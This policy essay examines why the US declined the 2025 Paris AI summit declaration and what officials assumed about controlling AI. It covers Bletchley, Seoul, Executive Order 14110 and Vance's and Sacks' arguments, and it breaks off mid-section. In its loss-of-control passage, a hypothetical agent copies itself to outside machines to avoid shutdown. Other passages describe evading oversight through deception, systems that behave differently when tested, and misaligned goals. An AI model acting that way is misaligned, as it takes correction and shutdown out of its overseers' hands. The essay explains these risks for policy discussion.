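# The US refusal of international AI safety commitments from 2025, and what it assumed about controlling AI

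## What governments had agreed on AI safety before 2025

In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It has since treated safety restrictions on AI mainly as a threat to American competitiveness and has opposed global governance of the technology. Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, by contrast, the US signed two rounds of international statements on AI safety, chaired a network of government testing bodies, and ordered American developers to report on their most powerful models.

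Nearly all of what governments had agreed concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. A single model can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data and cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it. That uncertainty is a large part of why governments began to treat frontier AI separately from older, narrower systems.

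### The Bletchley Declaration

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

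The safety framing, the view behind the Bletchley Declaration, holds that the risks from frontier AI are severe, that they cross borders, and that governments must therefore manage them together. The signatories wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation." But a government could accept that the risks are severe and cross borders, and still conclude that building the technology first is safer than agreeing on limits with rivals who may not keep them. The signatories did not take up that alternative.

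The governments made modest commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They accepted that national approaches might differ and endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so the worry that rules might slow the industry was there from the start. On the second day a smaller group discussed model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries (not including China), the EU and leading developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

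Vice President Kamala Harris represented the US at the summit. On the day it opened, she gave a speech in London, which the White House summarized in *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. She rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, and called companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step," with more to come.

### Misuse and loss of control

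The Bletchley signatories named two ways frontier AI could do great harm, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing between them.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system that works as they intend. For example, a terrorist group might ask a model how to grow and disperse a pathogen and get usable instructions. Because the danger lies in the user, the obvious defense is to treat AI as societies already treat explosives or poisons, by keeping it away from dangerous people, building safeguards into it and punishing those who abuse it.

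Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Suppose a company sets an AI agent to keep an online service running. A shutdown would interrupt the service, so the agent copies its own software to machines outside the company, and the engineers cannot find all the copies. Nobody meant any harm, and limiting the system to responsible users would not have helped.

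An AI system can learn to pursue a goal its developers never chose. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going there had earned the same reward as collecting the coin, so the developers could not tell which goal the agent had learned until they moved the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by a large group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses this experiment to explain misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with its developers' or users' intentions.

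Governments received the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), shortly before the Paris summit. Its definition of loss of control covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control." The 2026 edition focuses on cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and gives three conditions for them. A system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can get, the access to do harm. Both editions also describe a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, without any system working against them. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some consider catastrophic outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never gain the necessary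 capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

Controllability is the degree to which people can make an AI system do what they intend, notice when it does not, and stop or correct it. These abilities can fail separately. A chatbot that gives an obviously wrong answer has not done what its user intended, but the user can see the error and close the window. A system that behaves well in tests but differently in use is harder to control, because nobody knows that there is anything to stop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The word "reliably" sets a high standard, which an off switch that works only most of the time would not meet.

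### The Seoul summit

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. On the first day, leaders of the EU and ten countries, again including the US, signed a Seoul Declaration that described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. On the second day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory.

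The ministers described what a severe risk might be more specifically than the Bletchley signatories had. Their statement, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gave one example of misuse, a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It also named a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight," whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating without human approval. The US government had therefore agreed, nine months before the Paris summit, that loss of control could be a severe risk. The ministers planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but they were not obliged to do either.

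Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made more concrete promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. A company that could not do so undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." Each company was to publish a safety framework along these lines by the French summit.

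That last undertaking was the closest either summit came to a stop rule, and the companies would apply it almost entirely themselves. A company would take advice on its thresholds from its home government "as appropriate," but it would set them and judge whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures." Many of the companies kept their promise in time for Paris, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's review of that meeting for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. None of them used the summit to present its framework.

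### The safety institutes and their network

Thresholds are of little use to a government that cannot measure whether a model has crossed one, and in 2023 the AI companies had most of the expertise to do that. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes to acquire it. The UK's came first, with £100 million of initial funding according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Harris announced the American one in her London speech. Their job was to test models and develop testing methods, and developers did not need their approval to release a model.

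At Seoul the leaders agreed to link these bodies. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement at Seoul but did not become initial members, as CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

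The network's first joint exercise was a trial of testing methods. American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in procedure could affect the results. This matters to the network's purpose because two governments that get different scores for the same model cannot easily agree on whether it has crossed a common threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the exercise in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). American officials also gave a commercial reason there for taking part, saying they hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation."

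The network continued after the change of administration in Washington. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator and the US still a member, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the main domestic measure, an executive order, on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*). It covered civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

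Section 4.2, the part most relevant to frontier developers, dealt with "dual-use foundation models." The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined these as large, broadly applicable models that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks. Two were forms of misuse, namely helping non-experts acquire weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation."

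Companies that were building these models, or meant to, had to give the government three kinds of information:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they secured them;
- who held the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and how the holders protected them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, including any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

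Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold for a model.

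Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September. The proposed reporting duty was light. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department said it thought that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above virtually every model then in use. It estimated the paperwork at 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours per company if fifteen had to file. No company needed permission to train or release a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and three weeks before the Paris summit.

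### Principles, pledges and binding restrictions

Commitments on AI differ in how much they bind. In a statement of principles, governments describe a problem and what they hope to do about it, as they did at Bletchley. A voluntary pledge is firmer because a named party promises particular conduct, but breaking the promise damages only that party's reputation. A binding restriction is a legal limit on developing or releasing AI. Examples would be a law requiring a license to train models above a certain size, or a power to block the release of a model that failed a safety test. Executive Order 14110 had legal force but was not a binding restriction, because it required developers to disclose what they were doing but did not limit it.

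The EU had gone furthest toward binding rules. Its AI Act became law in 2024, but it governs access to only the EU market, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. No international agreement in force capped the training of frontier models or gave any body the power to halt one.

Signing the Paris declaration also would not have committed a government to any legal limit on what its companies built. CSIS listed the declaration's concrete actions as a public-interest AI platform and incubator, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

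## The Paris summit and the two refusals to sign

Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, which was held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. France, the host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave most of its program to spreading AI and investing in it.

### How the host changed the subject

France began to move away from safety well before the change of administration in Washington. In the summer of 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) advised Paris to hone its alternative vision first. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, then made safety one of the summit's five themes, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The News International quoted her as saying, "We don't want to spend our time talking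 only about the risks." According to Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on a draft of the summit's declaration, she had also dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence."

France also brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, most of them advanced in AI. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and money. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe, with €150 billion pledged by a group of companies and investors and €50 billion that the Commission would add. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out," a line that Axios' *"Don't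 miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) took as typical of the three days.

In his closing address, Macron said that he wanted to cut red tape, but that AI needed rules because people would otherwise distrust it and turn away from it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). His argument for rules was about adoption, whereas the Bletchley signatories were worried about what the most capable models might do. A government concerned only with adoption has no particular reason to limit a dangerous model that the public likes.

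People who had come to discuss severe risks mostly did so away from the main summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants hastily arranged talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The organizers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room. CSIS found the side events lively, and several dealt with loss of control, which the leaders in the Grand Palais hardly discussed.

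When France hosted the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, it invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Brookings described this as a continuation of the Paris strategy.

### What the declaration contained

The Paris declaration, in full the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), runs to about two pages. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. It sets six priorities:

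- making AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides;
- making sure that AI is safe, secure and ethical, and also open, transparent and inclusive, while taking international frameworks into account;
- helping innovation to thrive and avoiding market concentration;
- steering AI's effects on work and labor markets in a good direction;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation, to promote coordination in international governance.

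The concrete steps were small by comparison. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded the public-interest platform to support shared work on data, open models, auditing and computing power. The signatories noted that they had discussed energy for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an energy observatory run with the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under a compact that the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

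The signatories cover safety in one short paragraph near the end. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity," meaning mainly false or manipulated content. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the declaration. The signatories do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they do not follow up the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. Transformer pointed out that they also do not say when or where governments will return to that plan.

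The statement's wording was mostly settled before the summit opened. The January 30 draft that Transformer published is almost identical to the text that the Élysée, the French president's office, released on February 11. All EU governments had endorsed the statement by February 6, according to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom therefore had at least several days to consider wording that hardly changed afterward.

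### How many signed

News reports and analyses report between 57 and 62 signatories, mainly because they count different things. The Élysée's list has 73 numbered lines. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The other 15 are bodies such as the UN, the European Commission, the OECD and the African Union Commission, along with research institutes, campaign groups and one AI company, Hugging Face. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website leaves out most of these bodies and adds Cambodia. It lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60.

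The best count is therefore 58 countries and two regional blocs. Cambodia may have signed late, since the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still join. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counts the two blocs as countries in its figure of "60 countries". CSIS's figure of 61 countries and blocs matches neither list, though adding Cambodia to the French list and counting Estonia twice would give 61.

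By any count, about twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley. China signed in Paris, although it had not signed the ministers' statement at Seoul. The US and the UK made the news for not signing, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had also signed at Bletchley, are on neither list of Paris signatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries had refused by the end of the second day. The lists show that these four did not sign, but not whether they refused.

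### Why the United States did not sign

Neither the US nor Britain immediately explained why it had not signed, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted that afternoon. Vice President JD Vance had just told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and many reports treated his speech as the explanation, although the declaration contained no regulation. The only public record of objections to the declaration's wording is what journalists heard from people around the talks.

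An official from a signatory country who had been present for talks on the text told the Financial Times that the declaration's language on multilateralism had put the Americans off (report available in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). The Times wrote that the US had pushed to remove language on inclusive and sustainable AI and on "international frameworks" (report available in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*). Politico's reporting, which heise online's *AI summit in Paris* summarized, also pointed to the words "sustainable" and "inclusive."

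The remaining complaint is the only one that touches on severe risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report from the first day that the US had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. EPC's *The Paris Summit* also lists these as American objections. The signatories kept the environment and the UN in the final text. It did not mention existential risk, but neither did the January 30 draft. If American officials did demand that existential risk be left out, they either did so very early in the new administration or were trying to keep out words that the French had no plan to include.

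These accounts are broadly consistent with each other and with the administration's other actions. In its first three weeks, it had begun to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and Worldcrunch noted that the declaration was the first international document drafted since Trump's return. A government on that course was unlikely to endorse a text that names coordination in international governance as a priority and has "inclusive and sustainable" in its title, and Transformer had doubted before the summit that it would. China's participation probably did not help. At the official dinner on the first evening, Vance left the room just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

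The US and the UK also declined to sign other texts at the summit, including one on military AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. Human oversight of weapons relates more closely to controlling AI than anything in the main declaration. But a government may avoid promises about its weapons for purely military reasons, so this refusal is weak evidence of what either country thought about controlling frontier AI.

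### The British refusal

Britain's refusal surprised people more, because Britain had started the summit series. A government spokesperson explained later that day that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but thought it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security." On its face, this was close to the opposite of the American objection, which was reportedly that the text contained too much about international governance.

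This may not have been the whole explanation. A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive," which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about vagueness. Heise relayed reports that the government saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation and did not want to oppose the US. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, citing Politico, reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, who attended in place of Prime Minister Keir Starmer, had called the US an "unignorable force" the day before. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

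Starmer's office denied following Washington and said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position," according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. Britain's other actions give the denial some support. At the same summit it joined a French-led coalition on sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to the word "sustainable" or to signing agreements there. The Times also reported that Kyle had promised that week to go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would cover American companies, which was unlikely to please the Trump administration.

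Commentators disagreed about why Britain refused to sign. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, took the refusal as a sign of alignment with the US. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that it could be a defense of the Bletchley legacy against a text that neglected it. Both motives may have played a part. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had combined them a week earlier in Transformer. He called the draft little more than platitudes, thought signing it would not be in the new US administration's interests, and said that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should "strongly consider" doing the same.

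### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Coming so soon after Paris, the new name looked to many like a second retreat, as in Meyer's (2025) headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a narrower change. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a criminal misuse team that works with the interior ministry, and would form closer ties to defense scientists. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said his department handled through other programs. He also said the institute's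 work "won't change."

Every example in that announcement is a form of misuse, but Britain had not dropped its concern about loss of control along with the word "safety." Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but could not ignore them, and that the institute would be "critical to this mission." He repeated the warning in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes a stronger remark by Kyle, that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that people must avoid it "at all costs."

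The new name was a political choice. In early 2025, talk of security was easier to defend than talk of safety, which critics around Trump associated with rules on bias and misinformation. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was concerned about the link with the military because it considers frontier models a source of security vulnerabilities. But in 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

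### Critics who wanted more on safety

Some of the declaration's sharpest critics thought governments should be doing far more about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a pause on training the largest models, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Its president, Max Tegmark, had praised France before the summit as a champion of international collaboration. Afterward he called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards," in a comment the Deccan Herald published. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk."

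Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He said three subjects needed more attention and should top the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, including by controlling the supply of AI chips; security risks, both from misuse and from "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems"; and preparing for large disruption of the labor market. Amodei thought AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had so far published voluntarily.

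Amodei wanted the US and its allies to stay ahead of China, and he also wanted governments to check on AI developers. His statement therefore didn't fit the division many reports drew between Vance, who wanted to win, and safety advocates, who wanted to slow down. Amodei had a commercial interest in chip restrictions, which would hold back Chinese competitors, but the transparency obligations he asked for would also apply to his own company.

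Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics, welcomed the move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, though they also saw the summit as a missed opportunity for global governance. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted the malleable term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them. This argument has some merit, though it doesn't show whether the fears are justified. The Bletchley signatories had used language broad enough for governments with very different beliefs to accept, so their agreement was weaker than it looked.

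Mike Bracken, a British consultant on digital government, thought all sides were paying too much attention to the declaration. He said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that money and institutions mattered more, and pointed to the sustainability coalition and Current AI, the new public-interest foundation. The coalition started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

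### What a refusal to sign can show

The Paris declaration calls for AI to be safe, but it says so little about severe risk that whether a government signed it reveals almost nothing about how seriously that government takes such risk. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) was among the reports that presented the event as a rejection of AI safety. France wrote the text and signed it, though the official who ran the summit had called catastrophic risk science fiction. Britain refused, and within two weeks its technology secretary was warning Parliament about dangers from the models themselves. An outsider could not tell from a refusal alone whether a government feared loss of control and refused because the text ignored the problem, or thought the whole idea absurd and refused because it disliked the UN.

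The American refusal is better evidence about international cooperation. The US had signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements, which were also non-binding, so fear of legal obligations cannot explain the change. The first time it had the chance, the new administration publicly stood apart from its allies rather than endorse language much milder than Bletchley's. It may have objected partly to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable." A text about severe risks alone, without those words, would have shown whether the administration objected to the wording or to international cooperation itself, but France did not propose one.

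American officials reportedly demanded that the document leave out existential risk. If so, they objected to the safety framing itself as well as to the other material it appeared with. They may have thought the risk wasn't real, or they may have thought it was real but not wanted other governments to use it as grounds for limiting American companies. Those are very different positions on whether AI can be controlled, and the best early evidence of which one they held is what Vance and other officials said.

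## The arguments American officials gave, and what they assumed about control

Vance spoke in Paris for about fifteen minutes and never mentioned losing control of AI. He brought up AI safety four times, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he had not come to talk about it, that "hand-wringing" about it would not win the future, and that large companies might have selfish reasons for demanding it. Near the end he added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window." None of this shows directly whether he thought people could control AI, but some of his arguments, though not all, work only if they can.

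### The case for not restricting AI yet

The speech was the administration's first full statement of the innovation-first position, the view that governments should speed AI development and treat safety restrictions mainly as a hindrance. Vance's main argument was that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, on a par with the steam engine or Bessemer steel. He said the industry was only now taking off and would succeed only if innovators took risks, so restricting it now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations." He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment, and expected over half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States.

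Vance objected to "excessive" regulation, to overregulation and to an "overly precautionary" regime. Hardly anyone defends excessive regulation, so his argument largely depended on showing that the proposed safety rules were excessive, and he gave no example of one that was. His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which he criticized for policing misinformation, and the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, whose costs he said had led some small firms to block European users. Those laws deal with online content and personal data, and have little in common with the model testing and risk thresholds that governments had discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, though they may well show that clumsy technology rules hurt small companies.

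Supporters filled in some of the reasoning. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a defense of "permissionless innovation," in which developers can build and release products without first proving them safe. R Street blamed layers of restrictive rules for Europe's weakness in digital technology. This view has merit, because people notice when a product hurts someone but can't count the useful products that a rule prevented.

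Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted new AI rules to be based on risk and to rely primarily on existing laws. That approach works for many harms, such as fraud. If someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter, a court can still punish the fraudster and compensate the victim. The approach works much less well for loss of control, because laws that apply after the harm is done only work if someone can be held responsible and people can still repair the damage.

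A government that waits to restrict AI is assuming that the dangers will either come from people it can identify or appear early enough and be simple enough to fix. Vance didn't state this assumption, but without something like it, AI's being a young technology is as good a reason to restrict it early as to leave it alone.

Vance's optimism about jobs also bears on control. He told the summit that AI would "never replace human beings" and that almost all of its most immediate uses supplemented the work people do. In Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, an interview with a New York Times columnist that May, he said people had predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, yet there were now more tellers than before, doing somewhat different jobs. Someone who works with an AI system can also notice its mistakes. If companies replace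 that person, they lose a check on the system, and enough such decisions would amount to the passive kind of loss of control.

Vance promised to fight for policies that would make AI help workers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had helped build a team on the subject before leaving OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* just after the speech that there was no plan to ensure that outcome. Sixteen months later, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, made a similar criticism in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), though he added that no other country seemed to have a thought-out plan either.

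Brundage was kinder about Vance's remark that safety would not go out the window. Reading between the lines, he thought Vance might accept safety rules if they were light, aimed at only the most extreme risks and free of influence from big companies. He also thought the remark acknowledged the problem more clearly than the leaked draft of the summit declaration had. This reading is plausible, but Vance's next words were "but focus matters," and he asked for a focus on opportunity.

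### The tool assumption

Vance ended by saying that his hosts had let him hold a sword the day before. It had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands." He applied the lesson to AI and warned that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

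The tool assumption is that AI is an instrument whose danger depends on who holds it. This is a short inference from Vance's comparison of AI to a sword. The comparison came in a closing anecdote, which is weak evidence by itself, but the dangers he described in the rest of the speech also had human culprits. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda, and that "massive players" might use it to censor people. His remedies were therefore to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

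So the assumption that AI is a tool justifies strict limits on who may obtain advanced chips or models, but gives little reason to limit what a trusted American company builds. Brundage, who was in Paris partly for a forum on AI security, welcomed Vance's promise to prevent theft. He took this to cover model weights and training secrets, and thought both parties could support such protection.

The comparison fails where a system acts without anyone wielding it. A saber does nothing by itself, but the AI agent in the coin experiment went wrong while its own developers were using it. Defenders of the tool assumption can reply that people still decide what AI systems are for. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in August 2025 that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function," meaning that they did not choose their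 own goals. Even if that is right, an agent given an innocent goal may still choose harmful steps toward it.

Some of Vance's later remarks fit the saber story poorly. He told Douthat that he worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots "who don't have their best interests at heart." In 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (Axios, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, 2026). Officers need no such warning about swords, which cannot make decisions. Vance evidently saw that people can give AI a kind of authority that they do not give to other weapons, though he may have been thinking only of bad choices by companies and commanders, which would still be misuse of a tool.

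### The gradual-progress assumption

The gradual-progress assumption is that AI will improve slowly enough for people to notice control problems in weak systems and respond before they face them in strong ones. If that is true, governments can wait even if the saber comparison is wrong. Sacks came closest to stating this assumption on August 9, 2025, in a long post on X that began "The Doomer narratives were wrong."

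His target was the idea of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a "godlike superintelligence." The full text, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), gives several reasons for thinking that events had gone the other way:

- the leading models were scoring about the same on standard tests;
- their developers kept overtaking one another, which he thought should not be possible in a rapid takeoff;
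- models were specializing, for example in coding or mathematics, instead of one becoming best at everything;
- people still had to give models context, prompt them heavily and check the results.

Five large American companies were competing hard, which Sacks called a "Goldilocks" situation. He thought the competition helped the country win the AI race and kept any one organization from gaining all the power. He feared AI itself less than an alliance of corporate and state power that would use AI for censorship.

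Sacks also wrote that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," a caveat that Axios included near the top of *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He stated that one version of a rapid takeoff had not happened by August 2025. His evidence gives only modest support to the inference that AI would keep improving at a manageable pace. Similar scores show that the companies are close together, but they are little evidence of how fast the companies are moving, since all five could be improving their models very quickly. The lack of a takeoff by August 2025 also could not refute forecasts for later years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April, put its takeoff in 2027.

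Sacks had a better argument about power. If several companies have similar models, a system that goes wrong will face others of about equal ability, and its owners' rivals will have strong reason to stop it. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AI. This is a reasonable answer to fears of a single all-powerful machine, but it assumes that the people in each human/AI pairing are in charge. If developers cannot reliably control their systems, competition produces several unreliable systems, built by companies afraid to slow down.

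The blog Marginal Revolution republished the post with approval and found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. It considered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two days before the post, a good model but not evidence for extreme scenarios. Fortune (2025) interpreted Sacks as describing an economy that was more competitive and more dependent on people than many had expected.

Vance himself expected gradual change in the labor market but possibly sudden change in security. He agreed with Douthat that he was predicting relatively slow change by forecasters' standards, but he was talking about jobs. A few minutes later he said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world with no cybersecurity, where a safe bank account was a relic of the past. A government that thinks security could change suddenly has less reason to wait until problems are obvious.

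### The repair assumption

Another possible assumption is that ordinary engineering can fix control problems as they appear, much as software companies fix bugs. This repair assumption would make waiting reasonable even if AI systems sometimes do what nobody intended. Neither Vance nor Sacks stated it, so it has to be inferred from policy.

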